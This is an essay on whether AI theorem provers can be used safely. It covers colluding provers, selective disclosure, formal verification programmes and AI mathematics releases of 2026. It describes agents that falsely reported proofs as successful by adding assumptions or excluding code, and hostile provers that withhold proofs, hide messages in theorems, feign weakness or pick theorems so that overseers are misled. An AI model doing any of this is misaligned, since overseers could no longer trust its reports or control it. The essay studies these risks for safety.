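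Earlier researchers had described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so adding even an irrelevant comment to one copy's code would end the cooperation. Barasz and colleagues studied a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit FairBot, provided that its axioms prove nothing false. When two FairBots meet, each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists all got the outcome wrong at first.

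They cooperate, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let C be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who reads the two programs can prove that if C has a proof, then C is true, since each program cooperates once it finds a proof that the other will.
2. By Löb's theorem, whenever the axioms of arithmetic prove "if C has a proof, then C is true", they also prove C.
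3. C therefore has a proof. Each program finds it and cooperates.

The original result let the programs search through proofs of any length. Critch showed that two programs with a limit on proof length also cooperate if the limit is high enough, even if they are quite different, as long as both follow a rule of this kind.

The theorem applies to Christiano's provers only if several further conditions hold. Their payoffs must be like those in the table's last column, because under the assumed goal joint silence benefits none of them. They must also know one another's code. If the operators start them all from the same program, each prover needs to know only its own code, and Critch notes that people can already give a theorem prover its source code and ask for proofs about it. Finally, each prover must follow something like FairBot's rule. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source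 Game Theory* (2026) confirms that mutual defection, which in the provers' game means answering honestly, remains a stable outcome even when programs can read each other's code, so cooperation is possible but not inevitable.

Christiano's procedure needs about eighty provers, but Barasz and colleagues left games with more than two players as an open problem. They also asked whether their theorems imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, and answered "no, not yet", mainly because a perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial. Language models can at least play games in which players read each other's source code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models submit readable programs as their moves, and saw both cooperative and deceptive strategies.

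The theorem rules out the comforting idea that AIs cannot cooperate if they never communicate. It does not show that a given set of provers would cooperate without communicating. But the operators need some assurance that their provers will not, and neither the theorem nor the 2010 discussion supplies any.

They could reduce the danger by giving the same theorem to several provers, since one valid proof establishes the theorem even if the other provers return nothing. If five provers each had an even chance of withholding a proof, all five would withhold it one time in 32 if they acted independently, but one time in two if they all reasoned alike. *How to safely use an optimizer* recommends comparing different oracles for this reason, but concedes in a footnote that the check would fail if every oracle above a certain ability adopted the same deceptive strategy. The oracles might, for example,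 all decline the same recognisable type of problem to trick people into relaxing the safety constraint.

### One theorem and one verdict

Most of these dangers disappear if people choose one theorem in advance, receive one verdict and ask nothing afterwards. They are not building a text from 0s and 1s, so the provers cannot lead them to a different string. The verdict cannot divert them to a second question that suits the prover better, and there is no later prover for an earlier one to help. Instead of the million possible sequences of 20 verdicts, there are two possible outcomes, or only one if the prover has no proof.

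A prover that has a proof can still withhold it, which keeps people from learning that the theorem is provable. People can limit the harm by deciding beforehand what they will do if the prover outputs 0. The safest plan is to do exactly what they would have done if they had never built the machine. Under this plan, withholding a proof only keeps people ignorant, and the prover can change what they do only by giving them a valid proof of a theorem they chose.

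## What proofs of theorems fixed in advance are good for

Even if the prover never withholds a proof, people learn only that a theorem they chose is provable. Bob thinks this is almost useless, because proving the Riemann hypothesis would not be a pivotal act and because the work in his own field is coming up with theorems. He says that MIRI has rarely been waiting to learn whether an exact statement was true, and then only for perhaps a week at a time.

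Alice still hopes for two hundred years of mathematical progress, and Bob grants that some fields would be decades ahead. But her safeguards reduce the gain, because mathematicians who never read the proofs would get no new methods from them. Even without a proof to read, a verdict on the Riemann hypothesis would be useful. Number theorists have proved many results that assume the hypothesis is true, and a verdict of 1 would remove that assumption from all of them.

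### Does a use of AI have to be pivotal?

Yudkowsky defended Bob's standard at length in a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is a later edition of that list. He expects that within two years of the first developer being able to destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to as well. Using the first developer's AI only for something harmless would not stop them, so he thinks somebody has to use AI for one very large task that prevents everyone else from building a dangerous system. His example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train AI. He does not recommend this and uses it only to indicate how much power the task would need. He claims that no task powerful enough to work is weak enough to be safe.

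Christiano rejected the standard itself in his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He argues that AI can greatly reduce the danger without any single decisive act, by speeding up research on alignment (making AIs pursue the goals people intend), demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up opportunities that a hostile AI would otherwise use to grow. If he is right, a machine that makes one contribution among many is still worth using, and people only need to ask how large its contribution is.

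Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about how fast AI will improve. Yudkowsky expects sharp jumps in ability, which would leave little time for small contributions to add up. Christiano expects AI to improve gradually and to help with safety research well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Bob's first reason therefore depends on a forecast about AI as well as on what the oracle can do.

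### A program meets its specification

People have been writing statements of this kind for decades. Almost everyone who uses an encryption program wants to know only that it never reads memory it shouldn't, not why, so a bare verdict is nearly as useful to them as the proof. The verdict also matters more here than in Bob's field. Researchers there can assume a theorem they are fairly sure of and move on, but an attacker will look for the one input in a billion on which the program fails.

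*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software solely to the need to write proofs by hand. Its agent ran unattended. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a larger experiment at a German security company, in which AI agents wrote and verified security software in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada suited to formal proof. Philipp supervised the agents, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and later Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and his role did not include writing code or proofs. The checking tool broke the claims about the software into 49,280 smaller statements, called proof obligations, and confirmed every one.

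One of the programs implements FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for something comparable. Philipp lowers this fortyfold time saving to twentyfold to allow for reviewing the work and preparing the agents' instructions, and warns that a single comparison is only illustrative.

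For most of the programs, the obligations ruled out certain errors, such as reading past the end of a list, but did not show that the program computed the right thing. In the program for SSH, a standard for secure connections, an agent put two ingredients of a secret key in the wrong order. Every obligation still passed, because nobody had stated the correct order as something to prove. The two computers even appeared to connect, and the fault was discovered when the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

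The agents also cheated. When one couldn't prove a statement, it marked the statement as an assumption and reported success. When new instructions forbade this, it excluded pieces of code from the proof instead. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) reports that agents working on numerical software also tended to weaken the statement or add unsound assumptions if that got a proof accepted. It recommends that human experts keep control of the specification and leave the local proof work to the agents.

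Yudkowsky's arrangement would block both tricks, because people fix the theorem and the verifier accepts only the listed axioms. The closest case in Philipp's collection is a hash map, which programs use to look up stored values. People wrote the code and the statements about what it should do, and the tool confirmed all 5,039 obligations. In most of the other work, the agents also wrote the programs and could choose any that would pass, which goes beyond what Bob accepted.

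Compilers translate programs into machine code, and a faulty one can introduce errors into a program that its author has proved correct. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, applies AI-written proofs to this problem and cites a separate project in which a researcher used language models to produce 10,000 lines of verified code and proof. All these results concern ordinary software, and none is a theorem about what an AI wants.

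### A cipher resists a class of attacks

Cryptographers can write these statements too. They define an attacker as any program that runs within a certain time, and call a cipher secure if every such attacker has only a tiny chance of learning anything about a message.

The difficult part is proving that a practical cipher has no fast attack. Practical ciphers protect many messages with one short key, and an attacker who knows a few of the messages can quickly check whether a guessed key is right. If every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve, the attacker could quickly find the key. A proof that no fast attack exists would therefore also settle the P versus NP problem. Philipp briefly set an agent to work on that problem and gave up, because the agent had no way to check whether it was making progress. A much stronger prover might succeed, and a verdict of 1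 would then be very valuable even without the proof, since the cipher's users need only know that no fast attack exists, though a 0 would tell them almost nothing. Cryptographers usually settle for proving a conditional theorem, that anyone who breaks the cipher could also solve some famous problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle*, a forum post, suggests 20 uses for such a machine, starting with a cipher that resists quantum computers. One reader replied that he already had a cipher that nobody could break even with infinite computing power. The post's author guessed that he meant the one-time pad, which combines each bit of a message with a secret random bit that is never used again. Someone who intercepts 101 can turn it into any three-bit message by assuming a different key, and so learns only the message's length. The theorem is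 easy to prove because the cipher requires its users to share, in secret and in advance, a key as long as everything they will ever send.

A theorem of this kind covers only the attacks in its definition. Another reader of the post asked why an AI that could copy a person's mind would not simply read the memory of whoever received the message. A more ordinary example in present software is a program that computes a cipher correctly but takes slightly longer for some keys than for others. An attacker who can time the program precisely can use the difference. Philipp looked for such leaks with measuring tools, because a proof that the output is right does not rule them out.

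### An AI design has a stated property

For AI alignment, people often cannot write down the statement to be proved. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* proposes calling an AI aligned if simulated copies of all living humans, given unlimited time to study the world it creates, would agree that it is. A reader objected that human memory is finite, and that minds enhanced enough to complete the study might no longer share our values. Someone would also have to define all those humans in the language of set theory before the prover could start.

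Other suggestions in the post have the same problem. One is to specify an AI that makes a certain amount of diamond and then stops. A reader answered that people had worked on a formal version of the diamond problem for years, and that a machine able to supply one would be more than a theorem prover. Another is a chatbot that is provably "helpful, harmless and honest", but somebody would first have to formalise those three words. The post assumes a machine that can take an informal problem, write the formal statement, prove it and explain the proof, all by itself. Several readers pointed out that a theorem prover normally starts from a statement that is already formal. The author conceded that perhaps two or three of the 20 uses were practical with AI built before a "singularity", but maintained that this was more than none.

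Researchers can state narrower properties exactly, such as that two FairBots cooperate. Experts who guessed wrongly about this claim would have learned from a verdict that they were wrong. But somebody had to invent FairBot before anyone could ask the question, and a verdict alone would not have led researchers to Löb's theorem, which helped others find more programs that cooperate. This example mostly supports Bob's second reason.

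Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, describes a different approach in *Provably Safe AI*. A program examined a neural network that had learned to add numbers, worked out the network's method and wrote it in Python. A proof tool then confirmed that the Python program adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark calls it a toy example. The theorem is about the Python program, so people would have to run that program in place of the network, or show separately that the two always agree. The approach also needs a definition of what is to be proved, and nobody has a definition of harmless advice comparable to that of correct addition.

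### Theorems about the physical world

Suppose people ask for a proof that a car travelling at 20 metres per second can stop within 30 metres. They have to tell the verifier how cars brake. If they write that the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, the stopping distance is

20² / (2 × 7) = 28.6 metres,

and the verifier returns 1. On ice, the same brakes might manage only 2 metres per second every second, and the car would need 100 metres. The proof has no mistake in it. It is about a car whose brakes always work as the statement describes, and no verifier can find out whether a real car is like that.

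This is less of a problem for theorems about programs than for theorems about roads, viruses or voters, because engineers build computers to follow exact rules.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, nevertheless propose to put such theorems at the centre of AI safety. They want AI systems to come with a guarantee made from three parts:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically what the AI's outputs would do to the world;
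- a **safety specification**, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which checks a proof that the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification in that world model.

The guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out. The approach does not depend on how the AI was built, so in principle it could work with an untrusted one. Dalrymple and colleagues compare it with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade, which made bridges safe to cross even though the engineers' models were never perfect.

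The proposal ranks world models by how much safety they would give. Opaque simulators learned from data are near the bottom, probability models that human experts have fully audited are in the middle, and models that follow provably from the laws of physics are near the top. Even perfect physics would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is poisonous also depends on what human cells are like, which people have to find out by observation.

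### What an imperfect model can guarantee

Critics might say that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, and give a simple formula. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the AI stays safe for n steps in the model, then the AI stays safe in reality with a probability of at least

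(1 − ε)^n.

Suppose the chance of error, ε, is one in a million per step and the AI takes one step per second. The guarantee is then about 92 per cent after a day and only 7 per cent after a month. These are lower limits, and the system may do much better. But ε has to come from evidence about the world, and it has to hold for the situations the AI brings about. A model that is nearly always right about ordinary driving may be wrong about the one manoeuvre an untrusted AI selects. The long proof with forty free swaps was dangerous for the same reason, because a hostile AI does not choose at random.

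Because human behaviour is particularly hard to predict, the proposal uses a model that lists everything a person might do, and the proof has to cover every case. This is safer than guessing what they will do, but a long list can make the theorem false. For example, if a pedestrian might step into the road at any moment, we can guarantee that a car will never hit one only if the car hardly moves.

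Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI could carry out a complicated plan to take over the world only if accurate prediction were possible, in which case people could have accurate models too. That doesn't quite follow, because people may not be able to read the AI's model, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or clarity. Their last reply, which is harder to dismiss, is that every safety plan makes assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them.

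*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay from August 2024, uses examples to argue that formal verification has limits. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for around 20 per cent of the risk, so perfect software would have reduced 50 failures in 100 to about 40. The gap between what can be modelled and the real system is much wider in biology. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a valid proof about a machine, a buyer would still need to establish that the machine they have is the one in the proof, with no hidden changes.

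One commenter objected that the essay had picked an impossible version of the task. A DNA synthesiser could provably refuse to make certain pathogens by comparing each order with a list, without anyone having to simulate a human body. The theorem would then be mostly about software. People can state such a theorem today, but it would not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, thinks the biological proposals would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but says it cannot replace work on AI safety, because developers who built only such tools would lose to those who built general AI.

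### The British programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme designed by David Dalrymple. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could run systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies what the AI produces before anyone uses it.

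In November 2025, Dalrymple cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. His new leading idea was a verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly rely on the internet. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency later also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, partly because it no longer thought developers might withhold dangerous AI from general release.

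Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, she writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme will run until the end of 2027, with cybersecurity as its first application. She points to an American project that showed the approach could work. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter that carried people.

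ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and does not say that modelling the physical world has failed. Its theoretical work still aims at physical systems, but funding has shifted towards theorems that people already know how to state. Ammann also expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine most carefully.

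### Checking and producing

In the list that MIRI republished, Yudkowsky makes a broader claim that would count against any plan for people to check what an AI produces. He says that no output of an advanced AI is both checkable by people and able to save the world once checked. He argues that if people cannot already save the world themselves, an output that would do so must depend on facts that the AI knows and they do not, so they cannot work out what the output would do.

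In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls this claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He says that checking is much easier than producing in virtually every field of research and development.

Formal proof is the clearest case against Yudkowsky's objection, but his objection concerns the consequences of an output, and a verifier checks only its validity. The verdict on a theorem fixed in advance avoids this problem because people already know both answers the AI could give. A design for a new kind of machine remains open to the objection, even if it comes with a valid proof about a model.

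Experience with software supports Christiano up to a point. Six hours of supervision replaced six weeks of work on FrodoKEM, and the misplaced input in the SSH key showed up in the first encrypted message. That test worked because other people had already built a correct version to test against, which nobody will have for the first AI of a new kind.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, suggests in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that most of his disagreement with Christiano is about how easy checking is. In the discussion of the post, he argues that a plan to hand alignment research to AI fails if people's survival depends on even one property they cannot check. Another participant replied that Christiano claims only that checking is easier than producing, not that it is easy. Both points can be true. If a design would take people a thousand years to produce and fifty to check,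 checking is easier than producing, but people who have to decide within a year still cannot check it in time.

AI has also begun to do the work that Bob said took up most of his field's time. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), an agent drafted definitions and theorems as well as proofs, and found a central concept that the human authors had also used. It needed two hours of computing, $70 and a day of review by an expert, while the human version took about five days to write. The draft contained wrong assumptions and slightly wrong definitions, and the expert caught many that the agent's simulated reviewers had missed. The expert also learned the correct specification of the problem from the agent's text. When a prover's goal is in doubt, this is the kind of influence that Bob wanted to prevent.

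## Who chooses the theorems

If a machine only proves theorems, people still have to find them, which is the part of the work that takes Bob's field the longest. Adamczewski and Bloom say that their own benchmark similarly tests whether an AI can solve problems but not whether it can find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the statement of a crucial lemma than to prove it. If the AI could suggest theorems too, as Alice proposes, it would be far more useful. The verifier would still check every proof, so the theorems would be as trustworthy as before, but the AI would decide which ones people see and in what order.

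Suppose that banks and governments use three ciphers, A, B and C. An AI has discovered that a large data centre could break A or B in a year, and that a laptop could break C in an afternoon. It proposes and proves two theorems, one showing that A is weak and the other that B is. Everyone moves to C. Both theorems are true, but the users would have been safer if they had never seen them. The AI could do nearly as much damage by proving all three weaknesses and leaving C until last, because by then the users would have spent years and a lot of money moving to it. If people had chosen the questions themselves and asked the same one about all three ciphers, they could at least have seen that the answer about C was missing.

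The AI could also hide messages in the theorems, as it could in the unused lines of a proof. For example, A → A is provable for any statement A, including one that encodes a message. Destroying the proof unread would not help, because people have to read the theorem to know what the AI has proved.

### Three proofs out of ten

Suppose people want to know whether a design for a new AI is safe. They cannot define safety exactly, but they can define ten properties that safe designs usually have. A safe design has each property with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.5, independently in both cases. Before seeing any proofs, they think the design is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. For simplicity, suppose also that the AI writing the proofs can prove every property the design has.

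If people pick three of the ten properties by lot and the AI proves all three, they have learned a good deal. A safe design has all three with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and an unsafe one with probability 0.5³ = 0.125, so

P(safe) = 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125) = 0.85.

Now let the AI pick the three properties and show only its successes. It can produce three proofs whenever the design has at least three of the ten properties, which is almost certain if the design is safe. If the design is unsafe, the ten properties are like ten coin tosses, with 1,024 equally likely results. One of these has no heads, 10 have one and 45 have two, which leaves 968 with three or more. An unsafe design therefore gets its three proofs with probability 968/1,024 = 0.945, and

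P(safe) = 1 / (1 + 0.945) = 0.51.

The proofs are equally valid whether the theorems are chosen by lot or by the AI, and they may even be the same three proofs. But choosing by lot would have exposed an unsafe design seven times in eight, while the AI's choice would have exposed it only about once in eighteen.

Very little choice is enough to spoil the evidence:

| Number of properties the AI can choose from | Probability of safety after three proofs |
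|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.50 |

An AI that invents its own properties has no fixed number of them to choose from, so people learn almost nothing about safety from its three proofs. People who know how the AI chose what to prove will keep their probability that it is safe at about 0.5. The danger is that others will mistake the three proofs for a fair sample and raise theirs to 0.85.

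### What a sceptical reader can force

Economists have studied sellers who cannot lie but can keep quiet. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that buyers can sometimes force such a seller to reveal everything by assuming the worst about whatever the seller leaves out.

Suppose used cars have inspection scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Every seller has an unforgeable certificate of their car's score, and buyers pay according to the score they expect. If no seller showed a certificate, buyers would expect 50. Sellers with scores above 50 would gain by showing theirs, and the remaining cars would average 25. Sellers with scores above 25 would then show theirs too, and the average would fall to 12.5. This continues until only the seller of the worst car has nothing to gain by showing a certificate, and buyers are right to treat a missing certificate as a score of 0.

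The same policy works on the ten properties if the AI wants people to accept the design and can prove every property the design has. People announce that they will treat any unproved property as one the design lacks. If the AI then shows only three proofs, people conclude that the design lacks the other seven properties, and the probability that it is safe falls below one in ten thousand. The AI therefore does best by showing every proof it has, as people wanted.

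Ronald Dye showed in 1985 why this can fail. Suppose half of the sellers never had their cars inspected and cannot prove that they have no certificate. Buyers can no longer treat silence as a score of 0, because many silent sellers have nothing to show. Sellers whose scores are below about 41 then keep quiet. Out of 1,000 sellers, 500 have no certificate and their cars average 50, while about 207 hide scores that average 21. The silent cars therefore average about 41, so a seller with a score of 10 who keeps quiet gets the price of a car that scores 41.

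A prover much abler than its readers can hide in the same way, because they do not know which proofs it could have shown them. Suppose a design is unsafe and has five of the ten properties, which is typical, and the AI proves all five. What people should conclude depends on how often they think it finds a proof of a property that the design has:

| Share of true properties that people think the AI can prove | Probability of safety they infer from five proofs |
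|---|---|
| All | 0.006 |
| Half | 0.80 |
| One in ten | 0.94 |

If people know that the AI could have proved anything true, the five gaps are a reason to reject the design. If they think the AI is a weak prover that did well to prove five theorems, they will probably build the design. An AI that wanted them to build it could therefore fail at easier theorems beforehand to make itself look weak.

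Grossman and Milgrom's buyers also know that the seller wants a high price. People who doubt a prover's goal lack this knowledge. If the AI's goal is for them to reject a safe design, their sceptical policy helps it, because it only has to leave out a few proofs. And if the AI writes its own list of theorems, people cannot apply the policy, since they cannot count a theorem as missing if they have never thought of it.

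### A design with a proof of one property

Bob gives three examples of tricks he fears could work on Alice's tiling agent, an AI whose successors keep its goals. In Pascal's mugging, somebody promises or threatens something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it outweighs every ordinary consideration. For example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^20 lives is worth 100 million lives in expectation, so an AI that multiplies the two numbers would obey a stranger who claimed to offer it. In what Bob calls probable environment hacking, an AI concludes that it is probably in a simulation and starts trying to please whoever it thinks is running it. The third example is blackmail, where an AI that gives in to threats gives other agents a reason to threaten it.

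A proof that the design is a tiling agent would establish that its successors keep the original goals, but it would rule out none of these faults. If the goals are bad, or if the design gives in to blackmail, the proved property could make the fault permanent. The theorem is true, but people want the property only in a design that is otherwise sound.

The AI in this case also chooses the design, which gives it more freedom than choosing the theorems does. If people fix the list of ten properties in advance and require all of them, a randomly drawn design that passes is safe with probability 0.997. But one unsafe design in 1,024 also has all ten properties, so about 977 in a million unsafe designs would pass. A hostile AI that can find one of them will submit it with ten valid proofs. The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 describe ordinary designs, so they don't apply to a design that an adversary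 found by searching for an exception.

A longer list would make exceptions rarer. With 40 independent properties, only about one unsafe design in a trillion would have them all. But real properties are unlikely to be independent, and a clever designer could look for a danger that none of them covers. People are in a much stronger position if they supply their own design and ask the AI only to prove things about it.

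Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the extreme case in 2010, in the comments on Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*. The question was whether people could accept a finished AI from a hostile superintelligence if it came with a proof that the new AI was "friendly", then the usual word for an AI whose goals are good for humanity. Yudkowsky thought such a proof would be useful only in the very unlikely situation where people could build a hostile superintelligence and verify a friendly mind it had made, but could not build a friendly AI themselves.

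He explained that the proofs he had in mind had a different purpose. They were meant for an AI that started out fairly stupid and was built by trusted people. The proofs would preserve its builders' good intentions while it rewrote itself perhaps a billion times, so those intentions had to be there from the beginning. Proving that a stranger's finished AI was friendly would require considerably stronger methods.

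Christiano considered it very unlikely that people would manage to build a friendly AI before a hostile one, and added that if he and Yudkowsky were both right, "then we are in trouble". He thought Yudkowsky underestimated what it means to have a superintelligence write the proof. People would need a formal language expressive enough to describe friendliness, in which something much cleverer than a person could find a proof, even if people could not find it themselves. He conceded that this might be as hard as the original problem.

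If people could write down everything they meant by friendliness, Christiano would be right that the designer's motives no longer mattered. Every design that passed would be friendly, so even a hostile AI could not choose a harmful one. But a theorem that covers only part of friendliness leaves the rest to the designer, which was Bob's objection to the tiling agent. The two positions differ mostly on whether people will be able to write the full statement, which nobody has done yet.

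Another participant took up Christiano's point that any theory of friendliness should allow people to prove friendliness for some restricted class of programs. Under the theory Yudkowsky had in mind, the theorem could be that the new program comes from a program already known to be friendly, through steps that each preserve friendliness. This would restrict the hostile AI to designs that can be reached from the trusted program, but people would have to build the first friendly program themselves, as Yudkowsky had said. A further suggestion was to give the superintelligence only smaller problems that have a secure method of proof, and never to accept a whole mind from it.

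### Four ways to choose

The practical options differ in who writes the statements and who picks from them:

| Arrangement | Who writes the statements | Who picks | What the AI can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list with every verdict reported | People | Nobody, since all are asked | Withhold proofs |
| Lot drawn from a fixed list | People | Chance | Withhold proofs |
| Menu | The AI | People | Leave things off the menu and write messages into what it includes |
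| Free suggestion | The AI | The AI | All of this, and choose the order and the moment |

A fixed list of theorems with every verdict reported gives people the most evidence. Its main drawback is that people have to think of all the theorems themselves, so they lose most of the benefit of an AI that can suggest them.

If people cannot ask about every property, they might draw lots to decide which ones to ask about. Drawing lots has another advantage when the AI supplies the design, provided that people make the draw after the design is final. An AI that knew which three properties people would ask about could use any unsafe design that has those three, and one in eight unsafe designs does. If it does not know, it can be certain of passing only with a design that has all ten. People have to make the draw themselves, with dice or something equally simple, because an AI that controlled the draw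 would again be choosing the properties.

When an AI offers a menu of properties, people make the final choice, but only from what the AI has selected. Suppose it offers five of the ten properties and proves all five. An unsafe design has at least five of the ten with probability 0.62, so the menu raises the probability that the design is safe only to 0.62. If the five had been chosen at random, that probability would have risen to 0.95. However carefully people then choose from the menu, their choice makes no difference, because the AI has already selected five properties it can prove.

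A menu of theorems chosen by an AI is less of a problem in pure mathematics, where people may only want an interesting theorem and can enjoy it whatever the AI left out. It becomes a problem when they treat the menu as a survey of what is true, or when they act on a theorem they would not have looked for.

Bob refuses free suggestion. For a single predetermined theorem, the set of accepted outputs has two members if people see only the verdict. With free suggestion, the set contains every theorem the AI can prove, and people read the one the AI picks. The verifier performs the same check in both cases.

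### Lists that change with the answers

A human-written list of theorems protects people from the AI's selection only if they finish it before the first answer arrives. But researchers normally use each answer to decide what to ask next.

Suppose an institute asks about one theorem a month for a year. If the prover returns 1, the institute follows up the result, and if it returns 0, the institute tries a rival approach. The twelfth theorem then depends on eleven verdicts, so it could be any of up to 2,048 statements. People would write that theorem themselves and would probably think it was their own idea. But a prover that could predict their reactions could lead them towards a particular statement by withholding some of the proofs it had, as with the laboratory's two designs.

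The institute could write all twelve theorems in January and keep to them, but then it could not follow up a surprise, which is a serious loss in research. It could instead write down in advance what it would ask after every possible series of verdicts. For three months this takes only seven theorems, and people could examine every sequence of theorems the prover might lead them through. For the whole year it would take 4,095.

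AIs' earlier answers have already influenced what people ask AIs to prove, and when. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, one of seven famous problems that people wrote long ago and that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it tried its model on these problems, and spent millions of dollars on computing, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of them.

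AI progress also affected OpenAI's wider choice of questions. The company expanded its tests on open problems because its models had outgrown its existing mathematics benchmarks, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports. Even a careful outside list can show the same effect. Bloom chose the conjectures for FrontierMath Erdős from those still open in August 2026, and by his rough estimate AIs had already solved three to five problems of that calibre, which removed them as candidates. Nothing suggests that any model was trying to influence these choices, and people had sensible reasons for each of them, but a prover with a wrong goal could use equally sensible reasons to influence which theorems people choose.

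### Two collections from 2026

FrontierMath Erdős and OpenAI's release of October 2026 both contain AI proofs of open problems, but they differ in who posed the problems and in the rules for what was made public. People made the selection in both cases, so it is easier to study than an AI's hidden choice would be.

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, built FrontierMath Erdős partly because the most impressive results had come from AI companies. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says these companies had disclosed little about their experiments. Adamczewski and Bloom call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", because nobody outside the companies knew how many problems the AIs had failed to solve.

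Bloom therefore chose the 68 conjectures before the models attempted them. He took them from the 652 problems still open on his website, and chose only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal if a person had found it. He admits the choice is subjective. Seven of the problems, for example, are about Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which different pairs always have different sums. An AI drafted the formal statements of 18 conjectures, but Bloom reviewed each draft.

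Five models then each made one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom report the outcomes of all 340 attempts, two of which they count as successes. GPT-6 Astra also disproved Erdős's 1931 conjecture during this run, but the attempt cost $405, so they did not count it, though it may be their most striking result. They list it separately, with the later attempts that did not follow the fixed rules. These later attempts produced further solutions, but 63 conjectures remain open. GPT-6 Astra attempted 56 of those at least twice, failing 172 times in total. Someone who saw only the five solutions might have thought that AI could now solve most problems of this kind.

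OpenAI disclosed much less at first. In August 2026, its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on long-standing problems. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without solving them. In September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* claimed that a newer model had solved more than 100 open problems, but the company had not yet published the solutions, so mathematicians could not check them.

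The advisory group, AGMAI, is an independent panel of mathematicians. It asked the mathematical community how AI companies should release such results and received more than 600 replies. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) sets out the group's recommendations. The first is that companies should stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use.

OpenAI continued, but its next release told people more. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced that the company was publishing its new results with statistics on the number of problems attempted, and said that it had drawn on AGMAI's advice. Grossman and Milgrom would predict roughly this, because readers who refuse to be impressed by successes alone give the sender a reason to reveal the rest.

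The release consisted of 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's own team compiled the collections of unsolved problems, as ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports, and the model attempted about 4,000 of them. Staff then picked out the results they considered especially significant, according to CHIP's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026).

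Leech, Fraser and Grietzer examined the collection a few days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems (about 234) and to have solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42 per cent, but Leech and colleagues note that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and repaired fourteen. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a sign error in one proof.

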